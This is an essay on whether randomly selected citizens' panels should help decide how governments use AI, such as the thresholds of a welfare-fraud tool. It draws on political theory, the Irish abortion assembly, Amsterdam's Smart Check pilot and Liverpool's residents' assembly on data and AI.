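Alrawi (2025), in *Regulating AI without the people*, accuses the EU of leaving its AI Act to technical experts and industry lobbyists, while ordinary citizens had little access to the consultations. This is an opinion piece, and its main example fits the argument only partly. Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused Franciska Manuputty, a single mother. They ordered her to repay €30,000, and she came to depend on food banks. But the Dutch Data Protection Authority later found that the system had used nationality illegally. The law was already clear on that point, so a citizen panel to define it would have helped her less than enforcement.

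Polling everyone avoids the problem of self-interested or unaccountable experts. Rahwan and his co-authors built a public survey on how driverless cars should behave in moral dilemmas, and it had collected more than 30 million decisions by 2017. Shen and colleagues object to adding up individual answers in this way because the participants cannot learn from the people who would suffer most. Wielinga and Buijsman add that a majority could decide what is fair to a minority without listening to it. The city might learn from a poll that 61 percent of residents prefer setting A, but not what to tell an honest applicant who asks why she should bear the burden.

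### Elected politicians and Himmelreich's objections

Elected politicians are missing from the argument so far. Voters can remove them, and part of their job is to justify decisions to the public. If the council can choose the threshold, the city may not need a panel.

Himmelreich (2022) makes this case in the most detail in *Against “Democratizing AI”*. He gives five reasons against having more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to use. Wielinga and Buijsman reply to most of them.

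Himmelreich argues first that the call for participation is weakly justified, because it does not meet any real need for legitimacy. By his criteria, power needs democratic legitimation if it coerces people or pervades their lives. But he thinks AI never has a pervasive impact by itself, since it always belongs to an institution that already has the relevant powers. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that software which checks compliance with welfare rules meets his criteria, because it both coerces people and affects them deeply. Himmelreich could still say that the welfare office needs legitimacy, not the software it uses. This is a fair point, and it suggests that a panel should consider the whole procedure, including the stopped payments, as well as the tool.

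Himmelreich also considers participation redundant because it overlaps with existing government. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that legislation leaves many important choices open. In their example, a law requiring generative AI to watermark its output would not amount to a democratic decision that companies may replace their translators with AI as long as the translations carry watermarks. But they accept that if a democratically legitimate law explicitly allows something, further democratic decisions are in principle unnecessary, unless the lawmakers neglected the people it affects. In the city's case, the argument for a panel on settings A and B is weak if the council has debated them, heard from applicants and voted for A. If the council only approved a budget line for "fraud analytics", no one whom voters can remove has chosen between A and B.

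His third objection is that participation takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice because the people with the most at stake often have the least time and money to spare. *The urban right to AI* (2026) replies that cities already pay for consultations on physical infrastructure. It proposes more participation for riskier systems, and comparing the cost of participation with the cost of harmful systems. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to help govern a system rather than design it, which demands less of their labour. They admit that this will not always be enough. Some people on benefits are too ill to work, including as participants. Others may not feel free to decline an invitation from the institution that decides about their income.

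Himmelreich also warns that participation is "morally myopic" and creates oversights and moral problems of its own. Wielinga and Buijsman do not answer this directly. A panel that looks closely at one tool may still miss what the general public misses, and it is unclear whether the panel would protect an unpopular minority.

Finally, Himmelreich denies that participation is the right response to the injustices that prompt calls for it, such as discriminatory hiring software. Wielinga and Buijsman think a process that truly represents oppressed groups would probably help, though they accept that other remedies may work better. The Dutch benefits case supports Himmelreich here, since a regulator who stopped the illegal use of nationality would have helped more than an assembly.

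Even some supporters of participation accept limits of this kind. *Power to the People?* (2022) concludes that democratic institutions and laws are better places to decide some values and norms. By contrast, *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accepts that democratising AI may have real drawbacks.

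Himmelreich also wants to change the present arrangements, by making the administrative and executive side of government more democratic. A panel that reports to the council would be one way to do that, and a public hearing followed by a recorded vote would be another. He and his critics therefore disagree less about a local advisory panel than the title of his paper suggests. He gives the city a good reason to ask first whether its elected politicians have made the choice, and to consider a panel if they have not.

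### What a panel shows about public opinion

The claim that a panel reveals the public's considered opinion comes mainly from James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed Deliberative Polling. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample, often several hundred people, before and after they deliberate.

One of these polls took place in Japan in 2011, when the government was considering private pension accounts. Support for the change fell from 69 percent of participants before deliberation to 29 percent afterwards, while support grew for a higher consumption tax to shore up the existing system. Fishkin attributes the shift to the risk each worker would have carried under the new scheme. An ordinary poll would have reported a large majority for a policy that most participants rejected after deliberating.

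According to Lafont's *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), such panels attract people because the lottery makes them mirror the population and deliberation filters out ill-informed or biased opinions. Ordinary elections provide only the first of these benefits, and expert committees only the second.

A small panel reflects the public less accurately. Suppose that 60 percent of residents would prefer setting B if they had all deliberated, and that the city picks people at random. In a group of 400, a majority would almost certainly prefer B. In a group of 24, there is about a one in five chance that 12 or fewer would, leaving B without a majority. Adjusting the draw for age and education may improve these odds somewhat, but members of a small group also influence one another, so the true error could be larger. A small jury can still find good reasons and expose bad ones,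 but it cannot claim to show what the whole city would conclude.

### Lafont's objection: blind deference

Lafont accepts for the sake of argument that a panel is perfectly representative, but still opposes giving it the power to decide. Like Cohen and Habermas, she thinks a policy is legitimate only if citizens can justify it to one another with reasons that everyone can reasonably accept. The panel's members may convince one another, but everyone else has to live with the result without having heard the reasons.

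Lafont considers two ways to defend a panel with decision-making power. One is that its decisions are better. But if quality is what matters, there is no obvious reason for the panel to mirror the population. The city could invite experts, add thoughtful foreigners, or exclude residents who are likely to be biased, as courts do when they select jurors. It would also be hard to explain why uninformed citizens should vote in elections. Lafont thinks this defence amounts to a more egalitarian kind of rule by experts.

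The other defence is that panel members are ordinary people like us, so we can trust them to decide as we would. Lafont replies that deliberation changes members' minds, as it is meant to. A Japanese worker who wanted a private pension account could not know whether she would have changed her mind had she taken part, so she would have to defer blindly to the panel to accept its decision.

Lafont later expanded this argument into a book. The *Journal of Deliberative Democracy* published a special issue on it, which *Democracy without Shortcuts* (Vrydagh, 2020) summarises. In one of the replies, Fishkin argued that nobody has to follow a panel blindly, because a well-run one shows why opinion changed. He also pointed out that the government has to decide something, and can only choose which public opinion to consider. It is better to consider the opinion people form after hearing the evidence,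 just as a jury should vote after the trial.

Fishkin admits that a panel leaves most people out. He describes a "trilemma" in which any two of political equality, deliberation and mass participation tend to undermine the third. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, traces the tension between deliberation and mass participation to a debate between Cohen and Habermas. Fishkin's solution is Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay all citizens to deliberate in their own communities. This might suit a national election, but it would hardly be practical for a city choosing the settings of its fraud software.

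Fishkin's reply is enough to justify listening to a panel, because a panel's later vote, like the jury's, is a better guide than its earlier one. But his reply does not show that residents who took no part have agreed to the result, so Lafont's objection still counts against a panel that decides alone. Lafont still looks for ways to use panels that would help citizens in general to deliberate and so make political decisions more legitimate.

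Lafont (2020) separates three senses of blind deference in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*: political, reflective and informational. With an advisory panel, the city's residents would have some protection against at least two of them. If the city publishes the panel's evidence, its reasons and the views of those who disagreed, residents are not short of information. If the council makes the final decision, residents keep some political control because they can vote the councillors out. But this protection depends on the council considering the report. If it adopts whatever the panel recommends without discussion, residents are still deferring to the panel.

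The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related argument that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on temporary panels and deliberation, and neglects the lasting publics that shape how people act together. In the city, these might include tenants' associations, unions and groups that represent welfare applicants. These groups will still be able to object after the panel has disbanded, but the council could more easily ignore them if it treated the panel's report as the voice of the people.

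### Competence and the four tasks of governance

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that many decisions about AI involve values, including what data to collect and what goal to set. It concedes that people without expertise should not make technical decisions, just as they should not diagnose patients. *The urban right to AI* proposes a similar division, in which residents have power over a system's objectives, its constraints and the risks it may impose, and experts do the technical work within those limits. Few residents can read a statistical model, and a panel has only a few days to learn, but *Democratic AI is Possible* notes that citizens' assemblies have dealt with problems of similar complexity with the help of teaching and expert advice.

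Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a forum essay from August, gives a more useful answer because it divides the governance of AI into four tasks. The essay discusses AI in general, but each task has an equivalent in the city:

- Articulating values. A panel says what the community cares about and how much risk it will accept. Xiyue thinks assemblies suit this task exceptionally well, because it calls for judgement about shared purposes and there is usually time to think. The essay's model is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while its members debated who should carry the burden. In the city, this is the choice between settings A and B.
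- Diagnosing incidents. If flags double overnight, someone has to find out whether a data feed has failed or a criminal group has sent in false claims. This takes speed and special knowledge, and it may be dangerous to share the details widely. The city should leave it to technical staff.
- Choosing emergency responses. Officials may have to act within hours, but they should still act within limits that the public can accept. Xiyue's solution is for an assembly to help set the limits beforehand. A panel could recommend that staff may switch the tool off at any time, but may not extend the delay to anyone's payment while they look for the fault.
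- Reviewing conduct. Afterwards, a panel can judge whether officials kept to accepted norms. It might ask why they left the tool running for nine days after the first complaints.

The essay supports its division of tasks with reasoning rather than tests of how well panels do each one. The division is still sound, and it answers much of the objection that citizens lack the necessary competence, because people can judge how long a family can reasonably wait for money without knowing how to write code.

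The tasks are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Before technicians can diagnose an incident, somebody has to decide what counts as one. If honest movers suddenly face a 14 percent risk of investigation while other honest applicants still face 10 percent, the software may be working as its designers intended. Whether this is a fault depends on which fairness measure the city has chosen, and that choice is a matter of values.

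Citizens also depend on experts for the facts behind a value choice. If the vendor shows the panel settings A and B but never mentions that the city could keep paying people during investigations, the panel will choose from an incomplete list. Shen and colleagues want researchers to build tools that help people without technical training understand the trade-offs between fairness measures. Such tools would help, but somebody still decides which trade-offs they show. The panel needs to be able to call its own witnesses and ask for figures that nobody has offered.

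### What conclusion the argument supports

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. The next month, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore argued for public involvement and objected that their statement mentions society only as a beneficiary. She proposed a global consultation through the major chatbots, then online deliberation between people, and finally citizens' assemblies around the world. This process would produce a constitution for AI that no court could enforce but that governments and campaigners could invoke, as they do the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She acknowledged that a text based on unrepresentative input would have limited legitimacy.

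She writes about frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, rather than software in a welfare office. Part of her case still applies to the city, since people should have a say in what others do to them in the name of their own protection. But her reasons for turning to the chatbot companies, that no world government exists and time may be short, do not apply. The city already has a council, courts and a known population, and it can wait a few months before switching on a fraud tool. Himmelreich's objection that participation duplicates existing government is therefore stronger against a city panel than against her global one.

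Who runs the process also matters. Chwalisz asked whether deliberation commissioned by an AI company can ever amount to real oversight of that company. The company chooses the questions and is free to ignore the answers. A city can do the same. It might let residents choose between two settings for an AI tool but never ask them whether the city should use it. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no real influence. They want communities to help set the objectives and risk thresholds of AI systems, not just comment on a finished plan.

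Despite these objections, when the law leaves a value choice open and elected politicians have not clearly made it, a public body has good reason to ask a representative panel for a reasoned answer before it sets the standards for its overseers. An accountable body such as the council should then adopt the answer or explain in public why it will not. The objections do rule out the stronger conclusion that overseers should apply whatever a panel decides because the panel speaks for the public. How much weight the answer should carry, and whether it should ever bind the council, are separate questions.

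This version of the argument does not assume that panels are wiser than councils. A council can reach a justified decision about the threshold by itself if it understands the options, listens to the people the city will use the tool on, and votes publicly. The case for a panel is strongest where this has not happened, for example where a contractor chose setting A during installation and no councillor knew about setting B.

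## Whether a citizens' panel can define rights that protect minorities

Most members of a panel choosing the city's fraud threshold will never have applied for welfare. They would gain from catching more fraud, because their taxes fund welfare, and they would not have to hand over their own bank statements. Rights exist partly to protect people in the applicants' position from a majority like this. A panel that represents the population will have the same majority, so critics conclude that it should not define anyone's rights.

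The objection matters in practice because AI often does the most harm to groups with few votes. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the risks are particularly acute for already marginalised groups, such as Black and minority ethnic people. It had heard, for example, about profiling software that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic prisoners.

### Dworkin, Waldron and Habermas

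The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, like the cards that beat any card of another suit. In his view, a right overrides the ordinary argument that a policy would leave the community better off overall. Suppose an honest applicant has a right to keep her bank statements private unless the city has a reason to suspect her in particular. The city then cannot justify reading them on the grounds that setting A finds 90 more wrongful claims than setting B.

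Dworkin also worried that a majority's opinion can include contempt for other people. Some residents want things for themselves, such as lower taxes, while others want things to happen to people they look down on, such as more investigations of welfare applicants. If officials simply count how many residents want each policy, contempt for a group becomes a reason to treat it worse. Dworkin thought rights should prevent that.

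Rights can override a majority's decision only if people agree on what those rights are. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) argues that people who take rights seriously still disagree about this. One resident may sincerely believe that the right to privacy forbids the city to demand bank statements, while another just as sincerely believes that it doesn't. Somebody has to settle the matter. Judges would also settle it by voting, and on the US Supreme Court five votes beat four however good the dissenters' reasons are. Waldron sees no adequate answer for a citizen who asks why those nine people should decide. Elected legislators can at least tell her that she had as much say as anyone else.

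Waldron thinks people use the phrase "tyranny of the majority" too loosely. A person can lose a vote about rights without having her rights violated, because the majority may be correct. The danger arises when the people whose rights are at stake are also the ones who lose the vote. He notes that this seldom happens with abortion, because many men and many women are on each side.

Dworkin argued that a majority has no authority over a person whose interests the other voters don't take seriously. If terrorists vote on a hostage's fate, giving the hostage a vote does not make the result legitimate. Waldron agrees that a majority's authority depends on voters trying in good faith to work out one another's rights, but he denies that it depends on their reaching the correct answer, because no political system could meet that condition.

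Waldron defends elected legislatures, which every adult can help to choose, so his argument gives weaker support to a citizens' panel. A panel of 50 gives only 50 people a say. The lottery gave other residents an equal chance of a seat but not an equal say, and any of them could ask why those 50 should decide. Waldron also assumes that most people care about other people's rights as well as their own. *In Defense of Judicial Review*, a reply to him, cites opinion research suggesting that Americans' commitment to individual rights is ambivalent. The city's case also comes close to the danger Waldron describes, because the applicants are the people investigated and would be a small minority on the panel.

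A footnote in Waldron's article suggests one limit on what a panel should decide. Dworkin had persuaded him that the passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on who goes overboard, although they may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws. By the same reasoning, a panel could help set a rule for all applicants but should not decide whether to investigate any one of them. This limit protects minorities only up to a point, because a general rule can still single people out. Another rule in Waldron's example is that the oldest passenger must leave, and everyone in the boat would know who that was. Similarly, a rule to investigate anyone who has moved twice in a year would apply to all applicants but could fall mainly on a minority.

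Jürgen Habermas argued that neither rights nor democracy comes first, because each presupposes the other. People cannot govern themselves without rights, because someone who fears losing her rent money if she speaks up cannot take part as an equal. But rights remain abstract until the people who live under them work out what they cover. Habermas gave the example of women's equality, where well-meant protections for working mothers sometimes made employers less willing to hire women. He concluded that nobody can state such a right properly until the women concerned have argued in public about which differences between people matter.

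In Habermas's view, a panel may help define a right if the people who need that right take part in the discussion. This is the best answer to the critics, but it makes the panel's legitimacy depend on who participates.

### The Irish Citizens' Assembly and the Eighth Amendment

Ireland has used a randomly selected assembly to reconsider a right that divided the country. In 1983, its voters approved the Eighth Amendment, which added Article 40.3.3 to the constitution. *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly* (Carolan, 2017) explains that the article committed the state to defend the right to life of the unborn, with due regard to the mother's equal right to life. Abortion remained illegal in almost all cases.

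In 2016 the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and an independent chair. According to the Hansard Society's *Bridging representative and direct democracy*, a polling company recruited the members at random to match the population on sex, age, geography and social class. The chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, told a parliamentary committee that over five weekends the members heard from 25 experts, 17 advocacy and other groups on both sides of the abortion debate, and six women whose pregnancies had been affected by the constitution's Eighth Amendment, which restricted abortion. The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions (Oireachtas, 2017).

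The members voted by secret ballot in April 2017 (Citizens' Assembly, 2017). They voted 79 to 12 against keeping the article in full, and 50 to 39 to replace or amend it rather than delete it. By 51 to 38, they chose a replacement that would let parliament legislate on abortion. They also recommended what the law should allow. Sixty-four percent supported abortion without restriction as to reason, although they disagreed about the time limit. Eighty percent supported abortion where the foetus has a significant abnormality that is unlikely to be fatal.

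A committee of 21 politicians then reviewed these recommendations and changed some of them. In the Oireachtas' *Joint Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution debate* (2017), members voted 14 to 6, with the chair abstaining, to delete the article without replacing it. The deputy who proposed this argued that parliament could already legislate, so a new clause would be unnecessary and confusing. The Oireachtas' *Article 40.3.3 should be repealed simpliciter* (2017) summarises the committee's final report, which recommended allowing abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks but rejected non-fatal foetal abnormality as a ground.

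The government nevertheless followed the assembly and proposed a replacement clause (Electoral Reform Society, *The Irish abortion referendum*). In May 2018 voters approved it by 1,429,981 to 723,632, or 66.4 percent (referendum.ie, *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*). Turnout was 64 percent.

The dispute fits Waldron's account better than Dworkin's, because both sides claimed a right. One member of the parliamentary committee said the article had made Ireland a beacon of human rights. But the UN Human Rights Committee had found in two cases that Ireland had violated women's rights, and called on it to allow abortion where the foetus has a fatal abnormality. Dworkin's idea that rights are trumps could not settle which claim should win, so the assembly, the parliamentary committee and the voters had to decide.

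However, the case is limited as evidence about minorities. Women are half the population, so they were never at risk of being absent from the assembly. Most people also already wanted change, so the assembly did not have to protect anyone from a hostile majority. A poll reported in The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* found that only 16 percent of the public wanted to keep the amendment as it was.

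The vote on non-fatal abnormalities is more revealing, because the assembly had no quota for disabled people and some people think that allowing abortion on this ground devalues disabled lives. One politician on the parliamentary committee said he had raised concerns about children with Down's syndrome from its first day. The committee voted 15 to 5 against allowing abortion without a time limit in these cases, according to the Oireachtas' *Completion of the Examination of the Report and Recommendations* (2017). Disabled members might not have changed the assembly's recommendation, and disabled people also disagree about abortion. But the parliamentary stage let politicians reconsider a recommendation that affected a group for which the organisers had set no quota. An Irish Times opinion piece, *Oireachtas committee has opened the door to abortion for disability*, objected that the committee's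 own proposal still allowed such abortions in the first 12 weeks, when a woman would not have to give a reason.

Same-sex marriage is a clearer example of a majority extending a right to a minority. The Constitutional Convention, an earlier Irish body that combined citizens with politicians, recommended it (Involve, *The Citizens' Assembly Behind The Irish Abortion Referendum*, 2018). Voters then approved it in a referendum by 1,201,607 votes to 734,300, or 62 percent in favour (referendum.ie, *Referendum on the Thirty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution (Marriage Equality) Bill 2015*). This shows that citizens can vote for rights they will never use themselves, but not what they would do for a group that most of them distrust, as many people distrust welfare applicants.

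### How many members of a small group a panel will include

A small group may have nobody on the panel at all. If organisers draw *n* people at random and a group makes up a share *p* of the population, the expected number of members from that group is *n* × *p*, and the chance of having none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose that 5 percent of the city's adults receive welfare and 1 percent are recently arrived refugees:

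| Panel size | Welfare recipients expected | Chance of none | Refugees expected | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.2 | 29% | 0.24 | 79% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99 | 5 | 0.6% | 1 | 37% |
| 300 | 15 | almost zero | 3 | 5% |

A panel of 50 will probably include a welfare recipient, but there is a 28 percent chance that it will include no more than one. It will probably include no refugees. The city would need a panel of about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one refugee.

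Organisers can avoid some of this by setting quotas, but only for traits they have thought of and can ask people about. The number of seats also limits how many groups the quotas can cover. A panel of 50 can reserve two or three seats for welfare recipients, but so few people cannot reflect the differences between single parents, disabled people and refugees on welfare.

A proportionate share doesn't give a group much power either. Three recipients would be outnumbered by 47 people who are not on welfare, so they could win only by persuading others. A lone recipient might also feel obliged to speak for everyone on welfare, and the other members might wrongly take her experience as typical. The city could avoid these problems by consulting a body of people it uses the tool on, which is roughly what Amsterdam did.

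### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, software to select welfare applications for investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more faulty applications. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents an investigation of the project by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The tool, trained on 3,400 past investigations, scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age.

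Starting in autumn 2021, Amsterdam officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others representing recipients' interests. After three meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that "such an experiment affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, the same share as in the invented city, and the council considered the algorithm disproportionate to the problem. A random panel of 50 residents would have included about two welfare recipients, since about 35,000 people in Amsterdam, roughly 4 percent of residents, were on welfare at the end of 2024.

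The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives more of the council's reasons. Members objected that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that the city was intruding on privacy more than it needed to, and that it was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables but did not stop the project.

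When officials tested the model in May 2022, it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The developers corrected this by reweighting each group's past cases in the training data, then ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. The tool's entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and staff training against automation bias. It also describes the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

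In the pilot, the tool flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the tool wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. The city's platform gives a milder account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method and the bias test was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more convincing because they analysed the pilot data, although the city ran the calculations for them to protect applicants' privacy.

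Officials also chose which fairness measure to equalise, a value choice that neither the Participation Council nor the elected city council had made. As with the invented city's recent movers, different measures gave different answers. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of all Dutch ones, but its flags were wrong less often for the non-Dutch (33 percent) than for the Dutch (40 percent). Officials chose to equalise the first measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged. The tool already wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and parents fared even worse after the correction for nationality. The city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. If the city had invited a recipient with children to help choose the groups to test, she might have asked about this.

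Amsterdam's approach belongs to a different tradition from citizens' panels. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) contrast participatory design, which seeks out the people a technology will affect, with deliberation among a random sample that represents the whole population. They reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them. Most projects consulted people on particular details instead of letting them make the main decisions, and some used substitutes for the affected people, including software. Amsterdam fits this pattern because the council influenced which variables the tool used but not whether the city went ahead with it.

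The Participation Council identified the risk of discrimination 20 months before the city stopped. That is a good reason to consult the people affected, but it doesn't prove that they judge better than a cross-section of the public, because nobody asked a random panel about Smart Check. The council may also have been certain to refuse. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that "we distrusted it from the start", and the pilot's manager thought it would never have agreed. A body of applicants and their advocates has as clear an interest in fewer investigations as taxpayers have in less fraud. Still, anybody could assess the council's argument about proportionality, and a general panel could have tested it against the case for the tool.

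The Participation Council's advice did not decide the outcome either. Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because he could not rule out discrimination. Two months later, the elected city council abolished the Participation Council. According to the published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. There is no evidence that Smart Check had anything to do with the abolition. But an advisory body that the city can abolish at its discretion cannot offer its members much security.

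### Remedies and their costs

*Oversampling* means giving a group more seats than its share of the population. The invented city could reserve 10 of 50 seats for welfare recipients instead of two or three. They would be less isolated and could disagree with one another, so the other members would see that recipients don't all think alike. However, the panel would no longer mirror the public, so its overall vote would be a worse guide to what residents would conclude. Organisers could correct the total by counting each recipient's vote as a quarter, but giving some members less of a vote seems hard to reconcile with equal respect.

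It would be better to publish the two groups' votes separately. Suppose the panel supports setting A by 32 to 18, with votes from 30 of the 40 other members but only two of the 10 recipients. The people who face the investigations were also outvoted, which is the pattern Waldron warned about. The elected city council should then examine the recommendation much more closely than it would if it saw only the 64 percent total.

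*Separate sessions* let the affected group discuss the tool alone before the full panel meets. People may describe an investigation more freely when nobody in the room thinks of them as a suspect. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* advises officials to put the people most affected at the centre of the conversation, and notes that a panel goes into depth with one group instead of reaching a broader public. Separate sessions take more time and money, and people who already agree may become more extreme when they talk only to each other. The rest of the panel may also treat the group's conclusions as moving testimony but vote as it would have anyway. The six women who spoke to the Irish assembly informed its members but had no vote. Requiring the panel to answer the group's objections in writing would make those objections harder to ignore.

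Legal advice helps most where the law is clear, because a lawyer can then tell the panel which legal minimums apply. The Irish members heard expert presentations on the legal consequences of keeping, repealing or amending the article. But a rule can be lawful and still unfair, and panel members may defer to the lawyer on questions of value. Waldron complains that precedents and the wording of texts distract courts from the real issue, and a forceful lawyer could distract a panel in the same way.

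*Supermajority rules* make it harder for a narrow majority to impose its view. If the city's panel required a two-thirds majority, the vote of 32 to 18 would fall two votes short. But the rule protects whoever prefers the existing arrangement, and that may not be the minority. In Ireland, the votes to replace the article (56 percent) and to let parliament legislate (57 percent) would both have failed under the same rule. The referendum would also have failed, by a fraction of a percentage point. A city that already uses setting A could keep it against the wishes of 60 percent of a panel. A fairer version would require two-thirds for recommendations that put new burdens on a group and a simple majority for those that reduce them, although members would sometimes disagree about which kind a recommendation was.

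*Judicial review* lets a court overrule the panel's result. Waldron's objections to it do not apply here, because he opposes letting judges strike down laws made by an elected legislature and leaves aside their power to review what officials do. He notes that almost everyone accepts that courts may require officials to stay within the law. An applicant can still sue a welfare office that adopts a panel's threshold.

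Other scholars defend a wider role for courts. In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, Fallon (2008) accepts for the sake of argument that judges may be no better than legislators at defining rights, but thinks both should be able to veto a law that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights, so that a violation gets through only if both miss it. In *Democracy and Judicial Review*, the political philosopher Annabelle Lever argues that judicial review lets individuals vindicate their rights against the government, as they do against one another, and that this is valuable whether or not judges decide better. For someone with little hope of winning a vote, the chance to sue may matter more than a seat on a panel. But a lawsuit takes money and time, and courts cannot help applicants whom the city treats lawfully but unfairly.

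The city should therefore keep the courts as a safeguard but not rely on them to choose the threshold. Oversampling recipients and publishing their votes separately would do more to inform that choice, and a private session beforehand would help recipients make better use of their seats.

A veto also protects people only if the alternative is better for them. After abandoning Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, who the city's own analysis had found wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people. Van der Vliet said her council had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory too. A panel that hears only about the software's errors cannot tell whether rejecting it would protect anyone, so the city should also give the panel the same figures for caseworkers.

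## How a citizens' panel on government AI is run

The people who organise a panel decide what its members hear, in what order, and what happens to their drafts. In one well-documented example, the Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly, 59 residents of the area around Liverpool, in north-west England, spent four days in March 2025 writing principles for how local organisations should use data and AI. Beckett and Fryer-Smith (2025) independently evaluated the assembly in *Residents’ Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation*. They followed the work from the planning stage, surveyed the residents four times and interviewed many of them. They wrote for the organisers and advised them during the process, but also recorded where the organisers had influenced the result.

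### The commissioning bodies and their two questions

Three organisations convened the assembly: the local NHS's Data into Action programme, the Liverpool City Region Combined Authority (the regional government), and the University of Liverpool's Civic Health Innovation Labs. The Combined Authority paid for it, according to the Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation* (2025). The cooperative, a research project at the university, designed and ran the assembly. The conveners expected to sign the charter that residents wrote, whose rules would apply to them.

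The organisers asked the residents what trustworthy and beneficial innovation in data and AI would look like for the region, and how residents, policymakers and experts should work together to make it happen. Both questions presupposed that innovation should go ahead. Residents could still object to particular uses, but neither question was about which uses the region should avoid.

The questions were broad because local stakeholders wanted principles that would apply to many projects and stay current. Broad questions also make agreement easier, because almost everybody wants AI to be trustworthy, including people who would disagree about whether the invented city should investigate 970 honest welfare applicants or 194. None of the 11 principles in the Civic Data Cooperative's *The Liverpool City Region Community Charter on Data and AI* (2025) settles that kind of trade-off.

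### From 21,000 letters to 59 residents

In January 2025 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels by lottery, wrote to 21,000 randomly chosen households. It sent a reminder postcard to 7,000 of them that were in more deprived areas. 523 people applied, about one for every 40 households. Beckett and Fryer-Smith estimated that the postcards brought in about 35 extra replies at £76 each, compared with about £22 for each reply to a letter. The people who replied after the postcard had much the same backgrounds as those who replied before it.

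The foundation then drew participants by lottery so that the group would match the region on gender, age, ethnicity, disability, qualifications, council area and knowledge of AI. Men, graduates, disabled people and members of ethnic minorities were overrepresented among the volunteers, while people aged 45 to 64 and people without qualifications were underrepresented. The final group came close to its targets on all of these traits but leaned slightly towards the better educated.

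The draw could not correct for the shortage of people who had never heard of AI, because only five applied and four later declined. The organisers tried to make up for this by showing the assembly quotations from people they had met at shorter events in 2024, but the people quoted could not answer questions or vote. Rempel (2025), one of the organisers, concedes in *From the people, for the community* that an assembly was not well suited to representing people with no knowledge of data and AI.

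The assembly met on two Thursdays and two Fridays, partly because the venue could not host it at weekends, and this timetable excluded other people. The organisers paid residents for their time and offered to write to their employers, which a couple of people accepted. They also offered childcare and interpreters for Polish and Arabic, but nobody used either. A couple of residents whose first language was not English looked disengaged at times, so some people may have needed help but not asked for it.

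### Why quotas make the lottery unequal

One of the main arguments for sortition is that everyone has the same chance of a seat, but quotas conflict with this. Suppose a panel has one seat for a woman and one for a man, and four women and two men volunteer. Each woman has a 1 in 4 chance and each man a 1 in 2 chance. No way of drawing names can meet both quotas and give all six volunteers the same chance.

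Overlapping quotas make the problem harder. Suppose that three of the four women and one of the two men have degrees, and that the panel must also include one person with a degree and one without. A woman with a degree can then serve only with the man who has none, and the woman without a degree can serve only with the man who has one. A simple method would pick the first member at random from all six volunteers, then pick the second from whoever fits. A better method would give each of the four possible pairs the same chance:

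| Volunteer | Simple method | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three women with a degree | 22% | 25% |
| The woman without a degree | 33% | 25% |
| The man with a degree | 33% | 25% |
| The man without a degree | 67% | 75% |

The better method raises the lowest chance from 22 to 25 percent, the highest it can go, but it also raises the highest chance. The second column is fairer if fairness means protecting the person with the worst odds, but choosing that definition is a value choice.

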